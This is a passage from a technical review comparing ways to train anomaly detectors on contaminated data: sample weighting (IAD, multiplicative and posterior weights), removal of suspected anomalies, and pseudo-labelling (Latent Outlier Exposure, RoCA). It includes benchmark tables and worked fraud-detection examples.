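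| Cardio (9.6%) | 64.5 → 85.3 | 86.9 → 90.3 | 70.7 → 68.7 |
| Thyroid (2.5%) | 78.3 → 86.7 | 96.3 → 97.3 | 92.1 → 95.3 |
| Satimage-2 (1.2%) | 86.7 → 97.6 | 99.7 → 99.8 | 88.6 → 99.9 |

IAD improved 14 of the 15 results. The average gain was 11.6 points for Deep SVDD, 4.5 for the autoencoder and 1.6 for the flow. IAD produced large gains on Satimage-2, where only 71 of 5,803 samples are outliers, even though it gave almost half of the good data less than half weight.

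The effect on images was small. Kim and colleagues took one class of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images) as normal and mixed in other classes at 5%, 10% or 20%. Across 18 combinations of dataset, contamination ratio and base model, the change in AUC ranged from −1.0 to +2.2 points. At 0.1% contamination, IAD improved 13 of 21 results, worsened six and left two unchanged. As before, these low-contamination figures are very noisy, and Arrhythmia has only one anomaly.

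Kim and colleagues also trained five autoencoders on random 80% subsets of the data and averaged their scores. On Satellite this ensemble reached 63.1%, barely above the single autoencoder and well below IAD's 70.2%, so averaging out the randomness of training does not explain IAD's gain there.

Suppressing anomalies may not account for all of the gain. On every tabular dataset except Satellite, Deep SVDD with IAD scored higher on the contaminated data than plain Deep SVDD did at 0.1% contamination. On Cardio, the scores were 85.3% and 77.5%. Noise in the low-contamination figures could account for some of this, but extra training or a sharper focus on typical samples may also help Deep SVDD. On Satellite, by contrast, contamination lowered the flow's score by 23 points, and IAD recovered only two of them.

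Other weighting schemes for autoencoders have done well on industrial data. *Anomaly Detection under Contaminated Data* (2025), an earlier paper by Donné and colleagues, reports that iterative sample weighting improved on ordinary autoencoder training and on recent refinement methods. In their later comparison of several techniques on four industrial datasets, the gains were largest on time series but required substantially more computation. IAD also requires more computation because each round is another training run.

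### Which round to keep

More rounds do not always help, so the choice of round matters. The rule in step 5 sorts the samples by score after each round and counts how many have moved between the lower and upper halves. A low count means the ordering has settled. Kim and colleagues ignore smaller rank changes because neighbouring samples keep swapping places even late in training.

They compared the rule with the best round, which they could identify only because they had the true labels. On average, the rule achieved 58.7% of the improvement between the base model and that best round, compared with 46.1% for always stopping at the fifth round, 50.1% for always using the last round, and 35.9% for a rule based on finding a natural split in the scores.

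The best round's score tends to overstate the improvement, since the highest of 10 or 15 noisy results will often beat the base model by luck. For Deep SVDD on Fashion-MNIST with 5% contamination, the base model averaged 74.6% and the best round 83.9%. Someone without labels would have got the round that the rule chose, which averaged 73.6%.

The ordering can also settle while it is still wrong. The rule counts samples that cross the median, and when 1% of the data is contaminated, nearly all the samples near the median are normal. The rule does not count an anomaly that falls from the 99th percentile to the 60th. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that when contamination is low, the count may hardly change between rounds, and the rule can then stop too early. With the autoencoder, performance sometimes peaked in an early round and then declined. They suspect the autoencoder itself is the cause,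 because it does not estimate how likely a sample is and can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar samples well.

### How a low weight can perpetuate itself

Kim and colleagues tracked the sample weights of Deep SVDD on Arrhythmia, using the true labels to separate normal samples from anomalies. The average weights of the two groups clearly diverged, and over the rounds the weights clustered near 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues suggest a "self-enforcing effect", in which a sample with a low weight has little influence on training, so the model fits it worse, which raises its score and lowers its next weight. High weights grow through the same process.

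This loop works the same way whether or not the sample is bad. Suppose a bank's detector consists of one number, the typical payment, and the anomaly score is the squared distance from it. The training set contains payments of €80, €90, €100, €110 and €170. The first fit is their mean, €110. After one round of IAD weights, the weighted mean is about €102.

| Payment | First score | Weight | Second score | Next weight |
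|---|---|---|---|---|
| €80 | 900 | 0.007 | 480 | 0.00006 |
| €90 | 400 | 0.50 | 142 | 0.50 |
| €100 | 100 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.98 |
| €110 | 0 | 0.98 | 65 | 0.90 |
| €170 | 3,600 | 0 | 4,635 | 0 |

Down-weighting the €170 payment is correct if it is a fraud, but if it is honest, the detector has moved away from it and the next round will not restore its weight. The €80 payment got a low weight in the first round only because the €170 payment had pulled the mean upwards. The new centre is closer to the €80 payment and its score nearly halves, but its weight still falls a hundredfold because the median score has dropped by an even larger factor.

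IAD recomputes every weight from the current scores, so a sample's weight can recover if the model learns to handle it from similar samples with higher weights. A rare kind of honest payment has few similar samples, and if they all start with low weights, none can help the model learn the others.

### Cut-offs that spare most of the clean data

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection with Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection for Contaminated Training Data*, criticise IAD for treating every sample as potentially anomalous. Early in training, their own method removes only samples whose score exceeds

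$$s_{\text{med}} + \frac{3.5 \times \text{MAD}}{0.6745},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the scores from their own median. Dividing by 0.6745 turns it into an estimate of the standard deviation if the scores are Gaussian. For the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the MAD is 1 and the cut-off is 8.2, so four samples keep their full weight and only the outlier goes. In the exponential example, the rule would discard about 4% of the clean samples, whereas IAD cuts half of them below half weight.

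At 20% contamination, this cut-off is too high and leaves many anomalies in. Later in training, Lee and colleagues therefore fit two Gaussian curves to the scores, one for normal samples and one for anomalies, and give suspected anomalies less weight in the loss instead of always removing them. Cutting where the two curves cross works well at 20% contamination, but at 1% it removes many normal samples because the crossing point doesn't depend on how large each group is. Suppose a cut-off catches 90% of anomalies and 5% of normal samples. Out of 10,000 samples, it removes 1,800 anomalies and 400 normal samples at 20% contamination, but 90 anomalies and 495 normal samples at 1%.

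Rejecting some extra data may still help. Where the scores of normal and anomalous samples overlap, Lee and colleagues argue for rejecting 5 to 10 percentage points more than the true contamination ratio. In their MNIST example with 6 as the normal digit, rejecting the top 20% of scores gave an AUC of 93.6%, compared with 92.8% for the top 10%. This may partly explain why IAD's cut at the median does less damage than one might expect, though rejecting half of the data goes far beyond the margin they recommend.

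*CLEANet* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same sigmoid as IAD to time series, but the user sets its midpoint and slope in advance. If no sample's contamination score exceeds the midpoint, none falls below half weight. The score comes from a sample's nearest neighbours in the network's feature space rather than from its loss. Adding the weighted loss raised F1, which combines precision and recall, on all five datasets, by 0.024 on average and by 0.047 on server data from eBay. However, the published formula defines the score as the average similarity to the neighbours, while the paper treats a high score as a sign of contamination. Taken literally, the formula would give the lowest weights to the samples that most resemble their neighbours, so it is unclear which rule produced the gains.

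### The probability of being clean as a weight

Probability theory offers a weight that depends on the contamination ratio directly. Suppose that each label $y$ comes from one of two processes. With probability $1-\pi$ it comes from a clean process, which the model describes by $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, and with probability $\pi$ from a contaminating process $q(y\mid x)$. The likelihood of the label is then

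$$P(y\mid x) = (1-\pi)\,p_\theta(y\mid x) + \pi\, q(y\mid x).$$

Training maximises the logarithm of this. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla\log p_\theta$, its gradient with respect to the clean predictor's parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta \log P(y\mid x) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta}{(1-\pi)\,p_\theta+\pi q} = \underbrace{\frac{(1-\pi)\,p_\theta}{(1-\pi)\,p_\theta+\pi q}}_{r}\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta.$$

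By Bayes' rule, $r$ is the posterior probability that the sample is clean, given its label. Training on the mixture therefore gives the same step as ordinary training with each sample weighted by $r$. The weight follows from the assumption that there are two processes, so no separate weighting rule is necessary.

Writing $l = -\log p_\theta$ for the ordinary loss turns the weight into another sigmoid:

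$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,l-\beta}}, \qquad \beta = \log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi q}.$$

The slope is always 1, and the midpoint depends on how common contamination is and how well the contaminating process explains the label. The network gives the handwritten 3 from earlier a 95% probability of being a 3 and a 1% probability of being an 8. If wrong labels are uniform over the ten digits, $q$ is 0.1, and the weights are as follows.

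| Contamination ratio | Labelled "3" | Labelled "8" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 40% | 0.93 | 0.13 |

When wrong labels are rare, a surprising label is more likely to mean that the network is wrong, and the sample keeps most of its weight. Given the same scores, IAD would assign the same weights however common wrong labels were. But the posterior's advantage depends on reasonable values for $\pi$ and $q$. A planted or mislabelled sample that the clean model already fits well will also still get a high weight.

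### Learning the contamination along with the model

Leeney, Handley and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation*, learn $\pi$ and $q$ as well. Their network has three outputs: the clean prediction, the probability that an input's label is contaminated, and a distribution over the labels that contamination would produce. They train all three together on the mixture likelihood, without labels marking which samples are bad. Because $\pi$ depends on the input, the network can learn that contamination is common among photographs of cats and rare among those of ships.

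Leeney and colleagues argue that an "Occam penalty" prevents a flexible contamination model from explaining away every difficult sample. The model must spread a total probability of 1 over all possible labels. If it is uniform over ten classes, a sample that it explains entirely has a loss of at least $\log 10 = 2.3$, so flagging a sample lowers the loss only if the clean prediction's loss is higher than that. The penalty follows from the mathematics and has no strength parameter to set.

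It is weaker when the network learns $q$. A learned $q$ can give one label a probability near 1, and a flagged sample then adds almost nothing to the loss. The clean prediction and the contaminating distribution also have the same form, so exchanging them and replacing $\pi$ with $1-\pi$ leaves the likelihood unchanged. The likelihood alone therefore cannot determine which one is clean. The clean predictor can also fit the wrong labels itself, with $\pi$ close to 0. The method needs something else to favour the right solution, such as the tendency of networks to learn majority patterns first.

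Leeney and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one set of experiments, they changed a fraction of truck labels to automobile, bird to airplane, cat to dog and deer to horse. With 40% of the labels in those classes changed, their method reached 81.4% test accuracy, compared with 78.4% for plain cross-entropy and 80.2% for generalised cross-entropy, a robust loss between cross-entropy and absolute error. The 1.2-point lead over the robust loss is only about 1.4 times its standard error, if the runs are independent. The method also had the highest average accuracy at 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%.

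The new method was never the best when labels were replaced at random, which leaves no pattern for the contaminating distribution to capture. A loss based on the Student-t distribution, which discounts outliers, was best or tied for best up to 40% noise, and generalised cross-entropy was best at 50% and 60%. At 20% noise, the new method scored 85.8%, slightly below plain cross-entropy at 86.2%.

The learned contamination model mostly captured the systematic errors. For all four changed classes, it gave the highest probability to the wrong label that had actually been substituted, and the contamination probability rose for birds, cats and deer. It stayed low for trucks, where the clean predictor seems to have learned the wrong labels. The posterior separated clean from contaminated samples well even with 60% random noise. When 60% of the labels in a class had been changed to the same wrong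 class, the posterior misclassified some of the changed labels as clean. The wrong label is then in the majority, and the data alone cannot show which label is right.

These experiments are a mild test of weighting. The network learned from 512 fixed features that another network had extracted from the photographs, which leaves it less room to memorise wrong labels. Plain training still reached 84.8% with 40% random noise. In *Multiplicative Reweighting for Robust Neural Network Optimization* (Bar, Koren and Giryes, 2021), a network that learned directly from images fell to 69.2% at the same nominal noise level, so there was much more damage to repair. Leeney and colleagues compared their method with only four losses and acknowledge that a fuller test should include methods that select samples or correct the loss.

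Even exact values of $\pi$ and $q$ would not remove the bias that trust weights showed in the earlier bank example. A fifth of the labels there are contaminated, all of them marked "honest", so the recorded fraud rate of 30% is 0.8 times the clean predictor's rate. The clean predictor therefore gives a rate of 37.5%, as before, instead of the true 50%, because frauds are under-represented among the uncontaminated samples. The bias disappears when each input has only one possible class, as with a clear photograph.

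### Weights that accumulate the loss

A weight can also depend on a sample's whole history. Bar and colleagues borrow a rule from the theory of learning from expert advice, in which a forecaster gradually stops listening to experts who keep being wrong. Each training example plays the part of an expert. After every epoch its weight becomes

$$w_i \propto \exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{t} l_i(\theta_t)\Big),$$

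where the sum runs over the losses after all epochs so far and $\eta$ controls how quickly weights fall. The rule multiplies the old weight by $e^{-\eta l_i}$, hence the name multiplicative weights. It needs neither a trusted set nor an estimate of the contamination ratio.

Using the accumulated loss helps keep a wrongly labelled example's weight low after the network memorises it. Suppose a wrongly labelled digit has a loss of 4.6 for ten epochs, until the network memorises it and the loss falls to 0.05. A correctly labelled digit has a loss of 0.05 throughout. With $\eta = 0.1$, the wrong example has about 1% of the correct one's weight after ten epochs. Their losses are equal from then on, so the ratio stays at 1%, whereas a rule based on the current loss alone would give them equal weights. A good example that the network learned late would also be down-weighted, and its weight would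 recover only if its later losses fell below those of other examples.

Choosing weights to minimise the weighted loss, with a penalty for departing from equal weights, leads to the same exponential form. The penalty of Chen and colleagues sets some weights to exactly 0. If the penalty is instead $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the quantity to minimise for $n$ samples is

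$$\sum_i w_i l_i + \lambda\sum_i w_i\log(n w_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w_i \propto e^{-l_i/\lambda}$. Das and Bhuyan (2026), in *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, use a family of such divergences for industrial inspection images, alongside a few labelled anomalies. Reversing the divergence gives $w_i \propto 1/(l_i+\lambda)$, which reduces the weight of high-loss samples much less. For two samples with losses of 1 and 20, the exponential rule with $\lambda = 2$ gives the second 0.007% of the first one's weight, and the reversed rule with $\lambda = 1$ gives it nearly 10%. Das and Bhuyan compute the weights within each small training batch, so a sample's weight depends on the other samples in the batch, and the hardest clean samples lose weight even when the batch has no contamination.

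Bar and colleagues prove that multiplicative weighting converges, but it may converge to a useless solution in which one example has all the weight. They therefore allow a cap on each weight, although in their experiments the weights stayed in range without one. They also prove that multiplicative weighting recovers the clean solution in simple one-dimensional problems if fewer than half of the labels are wrong. In one of these problems, ordinary training with 40% wrong labels leaves the model only 60% confident in the right class, while the weighted version keeps becoming more confident, as it would on clean data.

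On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, multiplicative weights raised accuracy from 69.2% to 90.8%. With no added noise, they lowered it by 0.2 points. As a control, random weights reached 78.8% at 40% noise, so some of the improvement comes from disturbing the training rather than from identifying the right samples. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, accuracy was 68.9% with ordinary training, 70.0% with random weights and 70.7% with multiplicative weights.

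The gains were also small when the errors were less random. With 40% of labels flipped between fixed pairs of classes, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 78.5%, and with 40% input-dependent noise it rose from 50.5% to 52.3%. A network learns such errors more easily, so their losses fall before a large difference in weight can build up.

### Similarity to a learned prototype

Weights need not come from the loss at all. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Contamination-Resistant Anomaly Detection*, learn a prototype, a point in the feature space that represents normal samples. Samples known to be normal have a weight of 1. An unlabelled sample with features $z$ has the weight

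$$w = \frac{\cos(z, v)+1}{2},$$

where $v$ is the prototype and the cosine measures how closely the two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one. Unlike IAD's weights, these do not depend on a sample's rank, so every sample in a clean dataset can have a weight near 1. They are also mild, since a sample whose features are unrelated to the prototype still gets 0.5.

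The method needs a small labelled set containing both normal and anomalous samples. With 5% of samples labelled, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.9% on clean data to 97.3% at 10% contamination, while that of the best competing method, given the same labels, fell from 95.2% to 91.1%. It is unclear how much of this stability comes from the weights. AUC dropped sharply when Wang and colleagues removed the prototype, but this also removed the method's way of scoring new samples. They found that a single prototype worked best. They suggest that if there are several, some may drift towards the unlabelled anomalies, which would then receive high weights.

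## Labelling suspected anomalies during training and the errors this adds

A weight between 0 and 1 can at most stop an anomaly from influencing a detector, whereas labelling the anomaly can show the detector where normal data does not lie. Ordinary outlier exposure trains a detector on known anomalies. In Latent Outlier Exposure (LOE), a method by Qiu and colleagues, the labels are latent, or hidden, so the method has to guess them during training.

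Wrongly labelling a normal sample as an anomaly can do damage that giving it a low weight cannot. Suppose a bank's detector labels an honest traveller's purchase as an anomaly. Training then moves the purchase away from the region of normal payments, and similar purchases tend to move with it because all payments share one set of network parameters. Their anomaly scores rise, so the detector is more likely to label them as anomalies too the next time it ranks the payments. The training set, which already contained missed frauds, now also contains mislabelled honest payments. Kim and colleagues warn about this new source of outliers. The low weights in their own method, IAD, can also be self-reinforcing, but they do not push samples away from the normal region.

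### How Latent Outlier Exposure works

LOE needs a normal loss $L_n$, which is low for samples that fit the model, and an opposing anomaly loss $L_a$, which is low for samples that don't. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the method labels sample $x_i$ anomalous and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-y_i)\,L_n(x_i) + y_i\,L_a(x_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i = \alpha n,$$

where $\alpha$ is the contamination ratio that the user assumes. Labelling a sample anomalous changes the sum by $L_a - L_n$. For a fixed model, the best choice is therefore to label the $\alpha n$ samples with the largest difference

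$$S_i = L_n(x_i) - L_a(x_i).$$

For Deep SVDD with the inverse anomaly loss, this is $d^2 - 1/d^2$, where $d$ is the distance from the centre. It grows with distance, so the method simply labels the farthest samples. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train on the normal loss alone for one or two epochs.
2. In the next batch, compute $S_i$ for every sample and label the top fraction $\alpha$ anomalous.
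3. Take one gradient step, using $L_a$ for the labelled samples and $L_n$ for the rest.
4. Go back to step 2 with a new batch and new labels.

After training, the detector scores new samples by $L_n$ alone, because future anomalies may differ from those in the training set.

Qiu and colleagues point out that each update lowers the total loss, so the version that uses the whole dataset converges to a local optimum. The labels may still be wrong. Once the network has pushed the honest travellers far enough out, their anomaly loss is low, and minimising the objective does not bring them back.

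They also propose a soft version, since hard labels can be overconfident. It picks the same number of suspects but gives each one half the normal loss plus half the anomaly loss. The effect depends on the anomaly loss. Under Deep SVDD, the €900 payment at distance 3 had a slope of 6 as a normal sample and about −0.07 as an anomaly. Half of each gives 2.96, almost the same slope as a normal sample with a weight of 0.5.

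Most of the LOE experiments use neural transformation learning (NTL) as the base model. The network makes several altered versions of each sample and learns, for normal data, to make each version more similar to the original than to the other versions. Let $p$ be the original's share of each version's total similarity. For each version, the normal loss is $-\log p$ and the anomaly loss is $-\log(1-p)$. The slopes with respect to the log-odds of $p$ are $p-1$ for a normal label, $p$ for an anomaly label and $p-\tfrac12$ for a soft label. Suppose LOE wrongly flags an ordinary sample with $p = 0.8$. The correct slope is −0.2. A hard label makes it +0.8, which is four times as large and in the wrong direction, and a soft label makes it +0.3.

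### How many of the labels are false

When the assumed contamination ratio is correct, the number of false labels equals the number of missed anomalies. Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 payments are frauds. If the bank labels the 100 highest-scoring payments as anomalies and 70 of them are frauds, the other 30 labels are false, and 30 frauds still count as normal. If the bank assumes 20% contamination instead, it labels 200 payments, and at least 100 of those labels are false even if the ranking is perfect. If none of the payments are frauds, every label is false.

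Small batches add more errors because LOE labels a fixed share of each batch as anomalous, while the true share varies by chance and varies more in small batches. On CIFAR-10, Qiu and colleagues trained MHRot, a detector that learns to recognise how an image has been rotated or shifted, in batches of ten with 10% contamination, so LOE labelled one image per batch. With random batches, about 35% contain no anomaly ($0.9^{10} = 0.35$), so at least 35% of the labels were false however good the ranking was. For another detector, NTL, they used batches of 500, where about 5% of the labels would be false even with a perfect ranking.

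Even so, giving suspected anomalies hard labels raised the AUC of the detector with batches of ten from 84.0% to 86.4%, while removing them raised it only to 84.4%. Labelling can evidently help in some settings even when a large share of the labels are false.

### Labelling compared with removal

Qiu and colleagues compare LOE with blind training, which treats every sample as normal, and with Refine, which drops the top fraction $\alpha$ of each batch and trains on the rest. Refine is named after an earlier method that removed anomalies using an ensemble of detectors, but their version uses the current model's own scores. Refine and LOE therefore share the base model, the assumed ratio and nearly the same way of picking suspects, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of how to treat the samples they flag.

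The table gives AUC in per cent, with NTL as the base model. MVTec is a collection of photographs of industrial products and materials. Segmentation means locating the defective region in a photograph. The video comes from a surveillance camera above a pedestrian walkway.

| Task (contamination) | Blind | Refine | LOE, hard | LOE, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10%) | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
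| Fashion-MNIST (10%) | 85.0 | 89.1 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| MVTec, detection (20%) | 89.4 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| MVTec, segmentation (20%) | 95.09 | 96.09 | 93.29 | 96.11 |
| Video (10%) | 85.2 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 86.8 |
| Video (20%) | 76.0 | 74.9 | 59.6 | 79.2 |
| Video (30%) | 66.6 | 69.3 | 56.8 | 71.5 |

On CIFAR-10, blind training on contaminated data scored 4.4 points lower than training on clean data. Removing suspected anomalies recovered half of that loss, and labelling them recovered most of it. On Fashion-MNIST, labelling had an even larger advantage over removal, almost four points for the hard version.

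The video results are the strongest evidence that false labels can badly harm a detector. Hard labels did worse than blind training at every contamination level, by 16 points at 20% contamination. Soft labels, applied to the same number of suspects, did better than both blind training and removal. On MVTec segmentation at 20% contamination, hard labels again did worse than blind training, while soft labels and removal performed about equally.

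Qiu and colleagues do not explain why the video results are so much worse, but it may be because training on video also updated the network that produced the features. For CIFAR-10 and the other image sets, NTL used features from a large network whose parameters stayed fixed. When the network is updated, a false label could distort the features, which would make the next ranking less reliable.

They also tested 30 tabular datasets with 10% contamination. With NTL, average F1 was 40.6% for blind training, 56.6% for removal, 64.6% for hard labels and 67.0% for soft labels. Hard labels beat removal on 23 datasets, tied on three and did worse on four. Soft labels scored below blind training on only one dataset, and hard labels did so on four. One of those four was a letter-recognition set, where F1 was 36.4% with blind training, 25.4% with hard labels and 45.6% with soft labels.

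On some tabular datasets, the detector did better with contaminated training data than with clean data. On Cardio, it reached 73.0% with hard labels, 16.2 points above the same detector trained on clean data, while removing the suspected anomalies left it 11.6 points below that clean baseline. Removal could at best restore the clean training set, so the gain from hard labels must come largely from what the model learned from the labelled anomalies.

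Labelled anomalies help a detector more when future anomalies resemble them. These experiments favour labelling because their training and test anomalies were similar. Qiu and colleagues contaminated the tables and the MVTec features with anomalies from the test set, after adding random noise to those anomalies. For CIFAR-10, the training anomalies came from the same nine classes as the test anomalies. A bank facing a new type of fraud would gain less from labels on the old types, but false labels would still harm its detector.

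### When the assumed contamination ratio is wrong

Users rarely know the contamination ratio, so Qiu and colleagues varied the true and assumed ratios separately on CIFAR-10. An error of five percentage points in the assumed ratio lowered the hard version's AUC by at most 1.4 points. The hard version beat blind training in every combination, and it beat removal whenever the assumed ratio was too low. The soft version was particularly robust when the assumed ratio was too high, and it beat removal for errors of up to 15 points.

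One would expect this pattern from counting the false labels. If the assumed ratio is too low, LOE labels only the most extreme samples as anomalies, and most of them are. If the ratio is too high, it has to label normal samples as well. When 5% of the data is contaminated and the user assumes 20%, at least three in four anomaly labels are false. Soft labels halve the error from each false label, so they suit a user who would rather overestimate the ratio.

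Removal, unlike hard labelling, is safer when it flags too many samples than too few. As the previous section described, Lee and colleagues recommend rejecting 5 to 10 percentage points more than the true anomaly ratio, because losing a few normal samples does little harm. Following that advice with hard labels would mislabel normal samples as anomalies.

### IAD against three pseudo-labelling methods

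Kim and colleagues compared IAD with three methods that use pseudo-labels. DRAE uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error to split the training set into normal and anomalous samples. It then retrains the autoencoder to reconstruct the normal samples, with an added loss term that pushes the two groups' errors apart. SDOR and DAGPR start from a detector's output and repeatedly train a regression model on samples labelled normal or anomalous. SDOR uses a neural network, and DAGPR uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value from similar examples.

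The table gives AUC in per cent. It also includes the plain autoencoder and the plain normalising flow, which have no defence against contamination. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have 20% contamination, and the other datasets keep their original ratios.

| Dataset | DRAE | SDOR | DAGPR | IAD, autoencoder | Plain autoencoder | Plain flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 74.1 | 62.1 | 66.0 | 70.2 | 62.0 | 72.3 |
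| Arrhythmia | 77.2 | 74.1 | 80.7 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 84.4 |
| Cardio | 86.6 | 70.6 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 70.7 | 86.9 |
| Thyroid | 65.8 | 92.2 | 71.0 | 95.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Satimage-2 | 99.5 | 88.7 | 87.2 | 99.9 | 88.6 | 99.7 |
| MNIST | 78.2 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 90.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.9 | 75.1 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 87.2 |

On every dataset, a version of IAD gets the best result, and on five of the seven that version uses the flow. But the plain flow, with equal weights for all samples, beats all three pseudo-labelling methods on every dataset except Satellite. Most of IAD's lead over them therefore comes from the base model.

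The fairest comparison is between DRAE and IAD on the autoencoder, because Kim and colleagues gave both the same architecture. DRAE scores higher on four of the seven datasets (by 17.9 points on Cardio) and lower on the other three (by 29.5 points on Thyroid). Their averages are almost equal, at 80.0% for DRAE and 80.2% for IAD, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that IAD does not stand out here.

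These results show that pseudo-labels do not always do worse than weights, but not which of the two is safer, because DRAE and IAD also differ in other ways. DRAE has an extra separation term, and the main effect of its anomalous label is to drop a sample from the reconstruction training, which is closer to removal than to LOE's opposing loss. Kim and colleagues also had to rebuild DRAE from its published description, and they do not report how many of its labels were wrong.

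On Thyroid, DRAE did 26 points worse than the undefended autoencoder. False labels could be the cause, since only 2.5% of Thyroid is contaminated and a threshold that flags too many samples would flag mostly normal ones. However, DRAE reached 99.5% on Satimage-2, almost 11 points above the undefended autoencoder, even though only 1.2% of that dataset is contaminated.

On all five tables, SDOR's results are within 0.1 points of those from the plain autoencoder that supplied its first labels. The regression model seems to have learned to reproduce the autoencoder's ranking, including its mistakes. In this implementation, training SDOR on its own labels neither corrected the errors nor made them worse.

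### Weights, removal and labels on the same detector

Lee and colleagues come closest to running the missing experiment. They compared plain training, IAD, LOE, removal of the top 10% and their own adaptive rejection on the same base models. Adaptive rejection removes the most extreme samples and, after 15 epochs, also gives borderline suspects a weight of 0.1. LOE labelled 10% of the samples throughout. The table shows AUC in per cent for Deep SVDD. The last column averages 30 tabular datasets, and dashes mark combinations with no published result.

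| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 10% | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, 10% | Tables, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.7 | 84.6 | 92.4 | 85.5 | 57.8 |
| IAD weights | 92.5 | 85.9 | 92.2 | 87.7 | 62.9 |
| Top 10% removed | 91.8 | – | 92.2 | – | 64.7 |
| LOE labels | 84.6 | 86.9 | 90.3 | 91.0 | 68.6 |
| Adaptive rejection | 91.1 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 90.8 | 71.3 |

Every suspect in the clean columns is a normal sample, so those columns show the harm done by false suspicion alone. On MNIST, removing a tenth of the data lowered performance by 0.9 points, while labelling a tenth of it anomalous lowered performance by 8.1. On Fashion-MNIST, the drops were 0.2 and 2.1 points. IAD's weights lowered performance by 0.2 points on both datasets. For Deep SVDD, then, a wrong label does much more harm than a wrong removal or weight, as Kim and colleagues argued.

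At 10% contamination, correct labels helped LOE beat IAD by 1.0 point on MNIST and 3.3 points on Fashion-MNIST. The better choice depends on how likely the data is to be contaminated. If a user knows only that the data is either clean or 10% contaminated, then on these figures LOE has the higher expected AUC only when the probability of contamination is above 89% for MNIST or 37% for Fashion-MNIST.

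On tabular data with 20% contamination, labelling a tenth of the samples with LOE was 3.9 points better than removing a tenth, and removal was 1.8 points better than IAD's weights. LOE benefited from assuming half the true contamination rate, since underestimating is safer than overestimating when labelling, and from training anomalies that were again noisy copies of test anomalies. IAD was at a disadvantage because Lee and colleagues recomputed its weights within each batch instead of retraining the model in rounds, so their IAD results apply to its weighting formula and not the full method.

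With an autoencoder as the base model, the differences almost vanish. LOE scored 93.4% on clean MNIST and plain training 93.3%, so LOE's false labels did no harm. Labelling also helped little at 10% contamination, where LOE scored 87.4% and IAD 87.1%. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between base models to the normal loss, which is high for autoencoders and low for Deep SVDD. This fits the earlier slopes for the inverse anomaly loss, where labelling a sample with a high normal loss had nearly the same effect as removing it, while a false label on a sample with a low normal loss had a strong effect.

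Adaptive rejection, which uses no anomaly labels, had the best results on contaminated MNIST and tabular data and came within 0.2 points of LOE on contaminated Fashion-MNIST. Much of this performance probably comes from choosing suspects better. How it treats borderline suspects matters less. In a test with an autoencoder on MNIST, giving them a weight of 0.1 instead of 0 improved the result on clean data by only 0.2 points.

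### Finding suspects with several models

If the choice of suspects matters this much, scoring samples better may help more than treating the suspects differently. A single detector scores the samples it was trained on, so it may already have learned the anomalies among them. *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) splits the training images at random into five subsets and trains a model on each. All five models then score every image. Four of the five were not trained on that image, so an unusual defect that one model has learned should still get a high anomaly score from the others. The method averages the five scores, keeps the 40% of images with the lowest averages and trains a final detector on those.

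This method removes 60% of the images even when all of them are normal. Zhang and colleagues avoid pseudo-labels because inaccurate ones may teach the model wrong patterns. They tested the method on Real-IAD, a set of 150,000 photographs of 30 kinds of industrial object, and compared it with SoftPatch, which filters out noisy image patches and reduces the influence of those it misses.

| Contamination | Five-model screening | SoftPatch |
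|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4 | 91.4 |
| 10% | 91.5 | 90.9 |
| 20% | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| 40% | 87.0 | 89.3 |

The figures are AUC percentages for whole-image classification. Screening loses its lead as contamination rises, because each subset then contains more anomalies and the five models begin to learn the same defects. It still located defects better than SoftPatch at every contamination level. How much the screening itself contributes is unclear, because the final detector is recent and strong and there is no result for the same detector trained on all the images.

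### Labels that act as negative weights

*RoCA* applies LOE's procedure to time series, with a different anomaly loss. Its normal loss lies between 0 and 4 and measures how far a stretch of the series is from a learned centre. The anomaly loss is $\mu(4 - \text{normal loss})$, where $\mu$ is a constant. Its slope is therefore $-\mu$ times that of the normal loss, so labelling a sample anomalous is the same as giving it a weight of $-\mu$.

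On AIOps, a set of performance measurements from internet companies, the best setting was $\mu = 7$, so one false label cancels the effect of seven similar samples with correct labels. With this loss, giving a sample LOE's soft label would amount to removing it, because half of the normal loss plus half of the anomaly loss before it is multiplied by $\mu$ is always 2, whatever the model outputs.

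Labelling suspected anomalies raised F1 from 43.7% to 50.1% on AIOps, where 3.2% of the training data is anomalous. On UCR, a collection of time series with clean training data, F1 fell slightly, from 56.3% to 55.6%. The gain on AIOps is about equal to the standard deviation between runs, and the loss on UCR is well below it. On SWaT, sensor data from a water-treatment testbed, the best assumed contamination ratio was only 0.1%, and the method is sensitive to this setting, according to the paper.

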